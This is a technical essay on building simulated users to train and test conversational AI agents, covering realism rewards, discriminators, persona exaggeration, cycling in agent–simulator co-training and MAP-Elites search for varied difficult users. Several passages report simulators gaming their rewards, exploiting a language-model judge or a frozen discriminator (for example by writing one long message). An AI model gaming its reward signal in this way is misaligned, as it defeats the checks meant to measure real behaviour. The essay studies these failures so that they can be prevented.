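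As the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of that drop may come from faults in the simulator. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the task than the GPT-4o user did, and it often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Naous and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with people, so their results don't show whether 57.4% is closer to the score GPT-4o would get with human users.

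A model like this can serve as the reference in a KL penalty. The penalty takes little compute, but a strong one would preserve the reference model's omissions as well as its style.

### A judge that compares replies

Another substitute is a judge that tries to tell a simulated reply from a real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, call their version Turing-RL. At some point in a recorded conversation, an 8-billion-parameter simulator writes the user's next message. A much larger language model compares it with the message the person really sent, with that person's earlier messages for reference. The judge's score s runs from 1, if the recorded message seems clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated message does. The reward is

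r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the simulated message from a real one, and it earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a message that seems much more human than a real one has probably exploited the judge, which happened in their early experiments.

The cap also discourages caricature. Without it, a simulator whose messages score 7 half the time and 1 the other half would average 0.5, the same as a simulator that always scores 4. With the cap, it averages 0.33. A separate penalty discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

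The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chat conversations, participants picked the simulated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% before reinforcement learning. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. The 57% is significantly above one half, so even with the cap, people found the simulated chat messages slightly more human than the real ones. The test covered only single messages, so a simulator can pass it without behaving like a person over a whole conversation.

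### A discriminator that keeps learning

A discriminator learns to tell simulated users from real ones by training on examples of both. Let h(x) and u(x) be the probabilities that a real user and the simulator produce conversation x. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of each, its ideal estimate that x is real is

D(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + u(x)), so log[D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log[h(x) / u(x)].

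The right-hand side, averaged over the simulator's conversations, equals −KL(simulator ‖ real users). An ideal discriminator's log odds therefore give exactly the penalty in the objective above, and estimating them requires only a collection of human conversations.

This works only while the discriminator is up to date, because u changes as the simulator learns. Suppose 70% of real users spread a request over several short messages and 30% write one long message, while the simulator starts at 90% and 10%. The discriminator scores short messages at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.90) = 0.44 and a long message at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If every conversation that scores above 0.5 earns a reward, the simulator learns to write one long message every time. A frozen discriminator would still score that message at 0.75, but a retrained one would score it at 0.30 / (0.30 + 1.00) = 0.23, which is too low to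 earn the reward.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) saw nearly the same thing while developing UserLM-2.0 (*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*). With a discriminator trained only once, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. The table compares the rewards they tried.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that pass as natural | Valid conversations |
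|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language-model judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Both kinds of language-model judge did worse than no naturalness reward. This seems to conflict with the success of Turing-RL, but the tests differed. People and another language model evaluated Turing-RL one message at a time, while Gul and colleagues ran trained detectors on the user's side of whole conversations. A detector can pick up regularities that a human reader would miss.

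UserLM-2.0 starts from a model fine-tuned on human turns in the same way as UserLM. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies the task description, repeats itself word for word or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's subgoals that the user conveys. The judge has a detailed list of these subgoals, but the simulator receives only a more abstract description, so it can't get full coverage by paraphrasing the list. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator's estimate is above 0.5. Termination adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 if the user leaves too early.

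The discriminator receives only the user's messages and the task. When it also received the assistant's messages, it could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style. Half of its training data at each update comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, which should make it harder for the simulator to reuse an old way of fooling it.

A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, the user ends it, the user conveys at least 80% of the subgoals, and at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely real than simulated. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. The gap between UserLM-2.0 and real conversations widens on complicated tasks. With seven subgoals, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with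 82% of real ones.

Reinforcement learning raised UserLM-2.0's score from its starting point of 27.8%, mostly by keeping the simulator on task. Coverage rose from 76% to 88%, while the share of conversations that passed as natural rose only from 68.2% to 71.8%. The training also made the simulator easier for a specialized detector to recognize. On the strictest test, which used a discriminator trained to recognize one simulator, the average estimated probability that the simulator's conversations were real fell from 25.3% to 9.4%, compared with 96.4% for real conversations.

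*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) also retrains the discriminator, but in separate rounds. Its simulator plays users of a mental-health chatbot. Each message's score is the change it causes in the discriminator's log odds, and the scores add up to the change over the whole conversation. The simulator writes eight alternatives to each of the two least realistic messages, then learns to prefer the best alternative to the worst. The update discourages large departures from the previous round's simulator, which limits how far the simulator moves in each round but not how far it can end up from real users.

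After three rounds, staff who compared a real and a simulated conversation identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% (guessing would give 50%). The researchers also ran 14 versions of the chatbot and measured each one's error rate with simulated and with real users. The correlation between the two rates rose from 0.53 to 0.78. This is probably the more important result for training, because a simulator that exposes the same weaknesses as real users helps train the agent to fix them.

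### Reported thoughts and difficult behaviour

None of these rewards encourages the simulated user to be difficult. Phan and colleagues come closer with MIMESIS, which they train in three stages:

1. **Human conversations.** The model learns to predict the user's next message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections.
2. **Reported thoughts.** In a dataset called ThoughtTrace, people explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The model learns from 2,155 of these conversations to write a private thought before each message. The agent receives only the message.
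3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains on 24 tasks at once. In one of them, it plays a difficult customer in conversations with a frozen support agent.

The difficult behaviours also come from ThoughtTrace. GPT-5.6 labelled examples in the conversations and merged the labels into 13 categories. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user never stated (285 instances), followed by adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (94) and failing to answer a request for clarification (78). Others include contradicting an earlier statement and asking again for something the assistant has explained is unavailable.

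In two thirds of the support conversations, the simulator receives one of these behaviours to act out. The rest are neutral. A language model scores how clearly the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable point (p), how natural the user is (n) and whether the user is consistent with the facts of the case (c). The reward is

(2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

and it halves if the user merely describes the behaviour. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a user who does everything else perfectly but contradicts the facts still earns 0.9. The reward therefore gives only weak protection against impossible users, and there is no KL penalty to add to it. It also doesn't depend on whether the agent fails. The simulator learns to be difficult in ways that people are, but has no incentive to find the behaviour that this particular agent handles worst.

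### Is the difficulty right?

A simulator can sound human and still be too easy or too hard to serve. In the tau-bench test by Phan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the same GPT-5.5 agent served all of these customers:

| Customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Two raw pretrained Qwen models | 47.6% and 48.7% |
| Purpose-built simulators | Within 10.3 points of real people |

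An agent that trains with one of the commercial models gets rewarded for many conversations that would have failed with a person. By the same measure, training with the raw models would penalize the agent for failures that a person wouldn't have caused.

A simulator should match the agent's success rate with real people at each level of difficulty, not just on average. If an agent succeeds with 90% of people on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, a simulator that produces a 65% success rate on both has the right average but is off by 25 points on each. Phan and colleagues therefore group tasks by difficulty and average the gaps between simulated and real success rates, a measure called expected calibration error. The error was 0.069 for the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS, 0.188 for GPT-5.5, and 0.081 when people were compared with other people. On this measure, MIMESIS is about as close to real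 customers as they are to one another.

MIMESIS doesn't write like people, though. It scored 51.8 out of 100 on communication style, slightly below GPT-5.5's 55.2 and far below the 87.4 for people. Difficulty may matter more than style for training, since agents trained with MIMESIS did better with unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5.

### Written personas become caricatures

Changing the prompt takes much less work than training a simulator, but language models tend to exaggerate the traits they are told to show. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this directive amplification. Told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. When the researchers removed such instructions from tau-bench, the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages fell from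 1,218 characters to 514. The same persona can therefore be harder or easier for the agent depending on which model plays it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues) found that even with tau-bench's standard retail customers, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on the model that played them.

RealUserSim replaces written personas with profiles of 7,275 real ChatGPT users. Each profile consists of instructions with quotations from that user. For example, an instruction to hesitate with "hmm" comes with a few of the user's own hesitant sentences, which show the model how much to hesitate. With these profiles, simulated users matched the real ones on 45.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, up from 24.2%. The match on writing style was only 26.2%.

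On tau-bench retail tasks, the agent's average success rate across six simulator models was 61.4% with the original hand-written directions about emotion, 68.4% without them and 64.9% with real users' profiles. So the hand-written emotion made the simulated customers harder to deal with than real users' styles did, at least in retail. In the airline tasks, removing the directions made almost no difference.

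Some of the difficulty the profiles add is unfair. One customer was supposed to cancel two named reservations. With a terse profile, the customer just asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The prompt gives style the highest priority, which may encourage such omissions. Even when the style is realistic, it's still necessary to check that the user has supplied the necessary information.

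### When the agent changes

Simulators learn from conversations with an earlier agent but are used to train a better one. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show that this can make simulated users react unrealistically to the new agent. Developers often label recorded conversations after the fact, for example as "frustrated customer", and train a simulator to act according to the label. But the customer may have become frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful. The simulator learns the frustration as a trait of the customer, so the simulated customer gets angry even at a new agent that answers perfectly.

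In their example, an agent recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half the recorded conversations are labeled "purchase". A new agent that always recommends the better product should sell to 80% of customers. If the simulator draws its labels in the recorded proportions, the new agent sells to only 50%, because the label fixes the outcome before the agent speaks. An agent trained with this simulator would therefore learn nothing.

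Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the errors compound. They measure the ratio between the true and simulated probabilities of the user's messages. If the ratio at each turn has a variance of at least η, the overall ratio after T turns has a variance of at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η at 0.1, this minimum is 0.1 after one turn and about 1.6 after ten.

To test this, they trained simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants, then tested them with four others. With one of those four, which was very terse, real customers wrote 11.7 words per turn and expressed negative feelings 11.9% of the time. The standard simulator produced 25.4 words per turn and was negative 26.8% of the time.

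There are three remedies:

- Use only labels that were true before the conversation, such as "has little patience", and let frustration develop or not.
- Have the simulator update the user's state at every turn, using only the conversation so far.
- Give the simulator a description of the agent, such as its system prompt.

A simulator that combined the last two wrote 11.8 words per turn and was negative 12.2% of the time. But in reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour changes while its system prompt stays the same, so a description would soon be out of date. Updating the user's state needs no description and worked fairly well. With this method alone, the variance in how much the user wrote in the longest conversations was 1.44 times the human figure, compared with 7.19 times for the standard simulator.

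TRACER may have a related weakness. It rewards the simulated customer for ending with the same level of interest as a recorded customer and for getting there by a similar path. The comparison allows for differences in pace. If the recorded interest goes 1, 2, 3, 5 and the simulated interest goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, the paths match perfectly and the extra turn lowers the reward only slightly. With the assistant that real customers had used, people could barely distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones. With a better agent, though, a simulated customer who should now be persuaded would get a higher reward for refusing, as the recorded customer did. Training TRACER alongside an improving agent would require new recordings or a different reward.

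### Which methods reward difficulty?

Most of them don't.

| Method | Main source of realism | Reward for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM | Imitation of human turns | None |
| Turing-RL | Judge comparing real and simulated messages | None |
| DIAL | Discriminator retrained each round | None |
| UserLM-2.0 | Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | None |
| TRACER | Recorded outcomes and changes in interest | None |
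| MIMESIS | Human conversations, reported thoughts and a judge | For difficult behaviour, whether or not the agent fails |
| StressSim | Validity judge | For the agent's failure |

RealUserSim and the remedies in Controllable User Simulation don't reward difficulty. StressSim does, but it searches for behaviour without training the simulator's weights. Persona Policies also searches without training the weights, looking for human-like behaviour that leaves the task intact. None of these methods combines a reward for the agent's failure with a discriminator that keeps learning.

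Adding the agent's failure rate to a naturalness reward like UserLM-2.0's could favor unnatural users if the failure rate is weighted too heavily. Suppose the naturalness reward is 0 or 1 and the failure rate is multiplied by a weight w. An unnatural user who always makes the agent fail earns w, while a natural user who makes it fail 40% of the time earns 1 + 0.4w. The unnatural user earns more once w exceeds about 1.67.

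Even below that weight, a yes-or-no reward does not penalize the simulator for choosing the rarest behaviour that still passes. Retraining the discriminator adds this penalty. If 60% of simulated customers keep bringing up other trips and only 1% of real ones do, an ideal discriminator would give such a customer a 0.01 / 0.61 chance of being real, or under 2%. Until the next retraining, however, the simulator can keep earning the full reward for that behaviour.

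## Does competition between agent and simulated user settle, or go in circles?

When a simulator is rewarded for the agent's failures, it can return to a behaviour it gave up earlier because the agent is no longer prepared for it. The agent then relearns its old response. In this pattern, called cycling, both sides keep changing but the agent gets no better overall. Phan and colleagues prevent it by freezing their simulator before the agent starts to learn.

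### A game with no stable choice

Suppose Mia wants to book a flight. The agent can read the details back and ask her to confirm, or it can book at once. One version of Mia is impatient and often leaves when the agent asks her to confirm. The other has changed her mind about the departure time, but usually mentions this only if the agent asks. The success rates in the table are invented.

| | Impatient Mia | Mia who changes her mind |
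|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms first | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Agent acts at once | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The agent's reward is its success rate and the simulator's reward is the failure rate. Now let each side in turn switch to its best reply:

1. Mia is impatient, so the agent learns to act at once. Success is 0.9.
2. The simulator switches to the Mia who changes her mind. Success falls to 0.3.
3. The agent learns to confirm. Success rises to 0.9.
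4. The simulator switches back to the impatient Mia. Success falls to 0.4, and the agent learns to act at once again.

Success averages 0.625 however long this continues. When training stops, the developer gets whichever agent is current, which fails with one of the two Mias 60% or 70% of the time.

Smaller updates don't solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the agent confirms and q the probability that Mia is impatient. The success rate changes at a rate of 0.6 − 1.1q as p rises, and 0.6 − 1.1p as q rises. If each side takes very small steps to increase its own reward, p and q circle around the point where both equal 0.545. With larger simultaneous steps, they spiral outward. A KL penalty on either side can make them spiral inward instead, but it also moves the point where they settle towards the reference model.

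An agent that randomizes can remove the simulator's reason to switch. Its success rate is

0.9 − 0.5p with the impatient Mia, and 0.3 + 0.6p with the other.

The agent's two success rates are equal, at 62.7%, when p = 0.6/1.1 = 0.545. By the same calculation, if the simulator plays the impatient Mia 54.5% of the time, the agent can't do better by changing its strategy. This pair of strategies is the game's Nash equilibrium.

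The agent is limited to 62.7% only if it has to choose before it learns anything about Mia. In a conversation, it may be able to tell from her messages which version of her it is talking to. If it always could, it would succeed with 90% of each version, and the simulator would gain nothing by switching between them. Even if it guessed correctly 80% of the time, it would succeed with 80% of impatient Mias and 78% of the others. The simulator could then gain by hiding the clues, for instance by making the impatient Mia chatty until the agent asks her to confirm. A realism reward would discourage this if real impatient customers write tersely.

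The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) already uses this kind of recognition, drawing on the history of earlier hands to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play would. But opponents that adapt are harder to predict. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested a language model at three points during reinforcement learning, in a repeated game between a seeker and a hider. Against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, the model's average payoff per match rose from 29.6 to 38.3 as the seeker and from 25.1 to 33.4 as the hider. Against opponents that reasoned about the model's own play, its payoff stayed between −4.4 and 3.1, with no clear trend.

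### Forgetting and disengagement

Cycling requires a trade-off, as when confirming helps with one Mia and hurts with the other. An agent can also forget, which means losing a skill it could have kept without getting worse at anything else. Suppose it learns to find bookings for customers who have lost their reservation number, and the simulator then stops playing such customers. The agent is no longer rewarded for the skill, so later updates can erase it by accident.

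Success can also decline without an opponent. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks in simulated apps rose from 17% to 29% and then fell to 23%. Cycling can't explain the fall, because nothing in the environment was adapting to the agent.

Disengagement happens when one side wins so completely that learning stops. If every conversation fails, for example, the outcome gives neither side a learning signal. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) found that weak opponents also slowed a language model's learning and trapped it in poor strategies.

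A flat reward curve can indicate either equilibrium or disengagement. At the equilibrium of the Mia game, individual conversations still succeed and fail, but neither side can gain by changing its strategy. After disengagement, nearly all conversations end the same way, and there may be a better strategy that neither side ever tries.

### Playing against the past

In fictitious play, each side chooses its best reply to the other side's whole history instead of its latest move. If Mia has been impatient in 70% of past rounds, the agent chooses its best reply to a Mia who is impatient 70% of the time. The table shows fictitious play in the Mia game, starting from an agent that confirms and a Mia who is impatient. The right-hand column gives the success rate of an agent that picks one of its past strategies at random for each customer, against whichever Mia lowers that rate more.

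| Rounds | Agent has confirmed | Mia has been impatient | Success with the worse Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 33 | 67% | 55% | 56.7% |
| 100 | 51% | 51% | 60.6% |
| Equilibrium | 54.5% | 54.5% | 62.7% |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of past strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the latest strategy may not. In round 100, the agent still always confirms, and it would succeed with only 40% of impatient Mias. To benefit from the convergence, a developer has to keep the old agents and choose among them at random, or train one model to imitate the mixture.

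Adding a realism reward means the game is no longer zero-sum, but the guarantee still holds if that reward depends only on the simulator's own behaviour. In that case, subtracting the same amount from the agent's reward would make the game zero-sum again without changing the agent's best response. In a real conversation, the condition holds only approximately, because the agent's messages affect how natural the simulated user's replies seem.

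Computing an exact best reply to the whole history of opponents is impractical for language models, so developers save a pool of past opponents and draw some training partners from it. In Wang and colleagues' sales-call system, the current agent talks to the current customer in 70% of draws, the agent faces a past customer in 20%, and the customer faces a past agent in 10%. When the researchers removed both the pool and the slower updates for the customer, the sales agent's reward began an irreversible decline after about 25 iterations, and its messages turned into repetitive templates. They stopped the run at iteration 39 of 90. The experiment doesn't show which safeguard mattered. The failure also looks more like a breakdown than a cycle, because in a cycle the reward would have recovered.

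A pool may work better in conversation than the Mia game suggests. If the pool contains both versions of Mia and the agent can tell them apart, the agent does best by adapting to each, so a single agent can do well with the whole pool.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, has the clearest comparison of ways to choose opponents. The paper describes AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. The researchers measured strength with Elo, a rating that is higher for stronger players, and forgetting with the lowest win rate against any past version.

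| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | About 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version produced a strong player that lost to some of its predecessors. Training only against past versions prevented much of this but slowed learning, partly because the player spent many games on opponents it could already beat. Mixing the two equally avoided both problems.

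### Policy-space response oracles

A pool can contain many near-copies of one opponent and few of another. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much weight each opponent should get. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows when applied to agents and simulated users:

1. Start with one agent and one simulator. Have them talk, and record the average result in a table.
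2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of the existing agents and a mixture of the existing simulators, for example the equilibrium of the game in the table.
3. Train a new agent against the mixture of simulators, and a new simulator against the mixture of agents. The old models stay frozen.
4. Add the new models to the table, run the missing pairings and repeat.

The training method depends on the choice of mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent reproduces the chase in the Mia game, equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium mixture gives an older method called double oracle.

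Suppose double oracle starts with the confirming agent and the impatient Mia. The first round adds an agent that acts at once. That agent is the best choice in the table, so the second round adds the Mia who changes her mind. The table then contains the whole game. Its equilibrium is the 54.5% mixture, and no new reply improves on it.

With a finite number of strategies and exact best replies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game, but it may have to list every strategy first. A language model has far too many possible strategies for that, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies. Filling in the payoff table for 20 agents and 20 simulators, with 200 conversations per pair, also takes 80,000 conversations, on top of training 40 models. Each new model may have to relearn basic skills, so Lanctot and colleagues also built a version that trains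 a fixed number of models in parallel, each using slightly outdated copies of the others.

In a small poker game, both versions ended further from equilibrium than a form of fictitious play, but won more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their players had learned to recognize and exploit an opponent's flaws during a game. For customer service, where the user isn't trying to defeat the agent, that ability may be more useful than being close to equilibrium.

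### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar adds opponents whose job is to find weaknesses. Its league contains three kinds of player:

- **Main agents** are the ones the developers want to use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind, mostly those they lose to. The other 15% go to old main agents they can no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to a model trained on human games.
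- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat every player in the league. They also reset sometimes.

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1824 in a smaller test. There is no proof that the full league converges, but Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium among all saved players at each stage of training. This equilibrium gave old players little weight, which suggests that the league wasn't cycling.

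The main agents choose a past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is their win rate against it and k controls how strongly they favour hard opponents. With simulated users, this formula would give the most weight to an impossible user, for whom x is zero. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games can instead face past main agents, with weights proportional to x(1 − x), where x is now the exploiter's win rate against each one. This is the learnability formula, and it gives an impossible user no weight. It also guards against disengagement by giving a losing exploiter opponents it can sometimes beat.

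Resets could be especially useful for simulated users, because an exploiter that keeps restarting from a model of human customers has less time to drift into strange language or behaviour. But training a league takes a lot of compute. AlphaStar trained 12 players for 44 days with 32 of Google's specialized chips each, or about 17,000 chip-days in total, and saved almost 900 players. A league for one customer-service agent could be far smaller, but would still require training several simulators.

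### Recent evidence from language models

The most direct count of cycles comes from Core War, a programming game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and revise programs to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They counted a cycle whenever program A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. There were 77% fewer cycles when new programs played against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest.

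Despite the cycling, later programs defeated or tied more human-written programs that they hadn't faced in training, even when each round trained only against the latest winner. Cycles therefore don't prove that training has achieved nothing. The language model's weights stayed fixed in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about forgetting in a model that keeps learning.

*MARSHAL* (2025) trained the weights of language models by having them play games against themselves, and these models generalized better than models trained against fixed expert opponents. This supports using a changing opponent, but it doesn't show whether training against past opponents would have helped further.

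CoEvolve addresses forgetting by changing the agent's tasks and uses no simulated user. It flags a task when the agent scored at least 0.5 on a recent attempt but scores below 0.5 now. A language model reads the failed attempt, explores the same environment for related situations and writes new tasks. CoEvolve then checks the new tasks by running them. It also flags tasks with mixed results and tasks in which the agent did something it rarely does. The table gives average success on two tool-use benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter agent.

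| Training tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed synthetic tasks | 43.3% |
| With new tasks from random exploration | 45.4% |
| CoEvolve | 49.4% |
| CoEvolve without forgetting signals | 45.2% |
| CoEvolve without mixed-result signals | 47.2% |
| CoEvolve without rare-action signals | 47.2% |

Removing the forgetting signals reduced performance the most, leaving the agent no better off than with random exploration. The feedback steps took about 10 to 13% of training time, much less than a league would take. But a forgetting signal can appear even when the agent has forgotten nothing. If the agent has always succeeded on a task half the time, and the program stores five earlier attempts, chance alone triggers the signal on 48% of new attempts. The gain may come partly from practising tasks of intermediate difficulty.

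In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) study a different contest, using simulators of physical systems such as robots. An opponent looks for behaviour whose results the simulator predicts badly, and the simulator learns to correct those errors. The researchers prove that the two sides' strategies, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium if each side's average regret shrinks to zero. Regret here is how much better a player would have done with the best single fixed choice, not the gap between two agents.

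They say this rules out cycling, but it does so only for the averages. In the Mia game, too, the average settles while the latest strategies keep switching. The proof also requires the game to have a simple mathematical shape, which it generally doesn't have when the players are adjusting neural network weights.

Dann and colleagues tested stability on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with five runs of each method. With a tighter limit on the weight given to the hardest examples, training proceeded smoothly, and the final error in the most important situations was 0.077. With a looser limit, the error was 0.119 and varied more between runs, and with ordinary training it was 0.140. They treat the low variation between runs as evidence against oscillation. Comparing successive simulators within one run would be a more direct test, because runs that cycle could still end with similar errors.

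To use this method for simulated users, developers would need new conversations between humans and the current agent in each round, because the method measures the simulator's errors against how real users behave.

### How to measure cycling with simulated users

No co-training study of user simulators appears to have measured cycling directly. Yu and colleagues showed progress with unfamiliar users, but not whether their simulators returned to old behaviour.

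Wang and colleagues come closest, with two partial tests. They ran saved versions of the customer against the original sales agent and compared the wording of the customers' messages. Similarity was about 0.74 between early and late customers, and about 0.86 among late customers. So the customer's wording moved away from where it began and then became more stable, with no sign of returning. But customers with similar wording can still need different handling, as the two Mias do.

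Wang and colleagues also tested saved versions of the sales agent with one fixed customer simulator. The success rate rose early in training and then declined. They interpret the decline as the agent following a changing partner. Forgetting would produce the same curve, and testing with only one fixed customer can't distinguish the two explanations.

A full test would save both models at regular intervals and have every saved agent talk to every saved simulator. This is what the matrix would look like for the Mia game, where each agent trained against the user with the same number:

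| | User 1 (impatient) | User 2 (changes her mind) | User 3 (impatient) | User 4 (changes her mind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (acts at once) | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agent 2 (confirms) | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.4 | **0.9** |
| Agent 3 (acts at once) | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.3 |
| Agent 4 (confirms) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.9** |

A developer who tests each agent only with its own training partner sees 0.9 every time. Comparing the rows exposes the cycle, because agent 3 has the same results as agent 1, and agent 4 the same as agent 2. With real data, developers can calculate how similar each pair of rows is. If progress is steady, similarity keeps falling as the agents get further apart in training, whereas in a cycle it falls and then rises again. Kumar and colleagues' three-way definition doesn't carry over directly, because agents talk to users, not to one another.

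If later agents do worse with old users, they may have forgotten earlier skills. If recent agents all score near 0 or 1 with the latest users, the two sides have probably disengaged. An extra row for a strong reference agent helps identify impossible users, and an extra column for an unfamiliar simulator shows whether the agent is improving outside the contest.

Ten saved agents and ten saved simulators make 100 pairs. At 200 conversations per pair, the test takes 20,000 conversations, and the standard error of each pair's success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

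A low score between an early agent and a late simulator can reflect habits that particular partners developed together, and cross-play tests between separate training runs can help detect this. Lanctot and colleagues tested pairs of players that had learned laser tag together. When partners came from different runs, the average reward was 34% lower on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest. Training with the parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in negotiation, where two co-trained models reached agreement 97.4% of the time with each other but only about 71% of the time with copies of themselves.

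Developers can distinguish forgetting from a real trade-off by briefly training a copy of the latest agent on an equal mix of old and new users. If the copy regains its earlier success rate with the old users and keeps its current rate with the new ones, the agent had forgotten a skill it could have kept. If the copy gets worse with the new users whenever it improves with the old ones, the trade-off is probably real, at least for an agent that can't tell the users apart.

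## How can a search find many kinds of difficult user?

Training against past simulated users helps little if they are all difficult in the same way, and a search that rewards only difficulty tends to produce such a pool. Suppose half the candidates are customers who change their minds, and the agent fails with them 60% of the time. The other half give one detail per message, and the agent fails with them 50% of the time. In each round, the program copies candidates in proportion to the agent's failure rate with them. The ratio of the first kind to the second is then multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round, so customers who change their minds make up 86% of the pool after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. By then, customers who give one detail per message have almost disappeared from training, although the agent fails with them nearly as often.

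Mouret and Clune (2015) observe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that search algorithms tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions, even with techniques that encourage diversity. Random changes to the candidates don't reliably prevent this. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in adversarial testing, where a search guided by a single score can keep selecting one family of attacks.

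One remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the reward, as some of the methods cited in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* do. But the designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and a simulated user can earn it by being odd without being difficult. Quality-diversity search avoids weighing novelty against difficulty by making each candidate compete only with others of its own kind.

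### MAP-Elites on a three-by-three grid

The best-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune give the standard version:

1. Choose a score, and a few dimensions on which the solutions should differ.
2. Divide each dimension into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.
3. Generate some random solutions, test them and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
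4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution.
5. Test the copy. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.
6. Repeat the last two steps until time runs out.

For simulated users, a solution can be a prompt, scored by the share of valid conversations in which the agent fails. The invented grid below sorts versions of Mia by patience and how she discloses information, and two of its cells change.

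| | Volunteers details | Answers when asked | One detail per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fairly patient | 0.15 | 0.30 → **0.40** | empty |
| Impatient | 0.25 | 0.45 | empty → **0.60** |

In the first update, the program picks the version of Mia who is patient and gives one detail per message. A language model rewrites her prompt so that she complains whenever the agent repeats a question. The agent fails in 12 of 20 test conversations with the new version, and her behaviour in them places her in the bottom right cell. That cell is empty, so the program adds her with a score of 0.60.

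In the second update, the program picks this new Mia. The language model makes her calmer and has her answer each question fully but in a roundabout way. She now belongs in the middle cell. The agent fails in 8 of 20 conversations, which gives her a score of 0.40, so she replaces the Mia who scored 0.30. A search for the single hardest user would have discarded her, because 0.40 is less than 0.60.

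Her parent came from a different cell. Mouret and Clune consider this one of the method's strengths, because a good solution from one cell may be a better starting point for another cell than anything found there so far.

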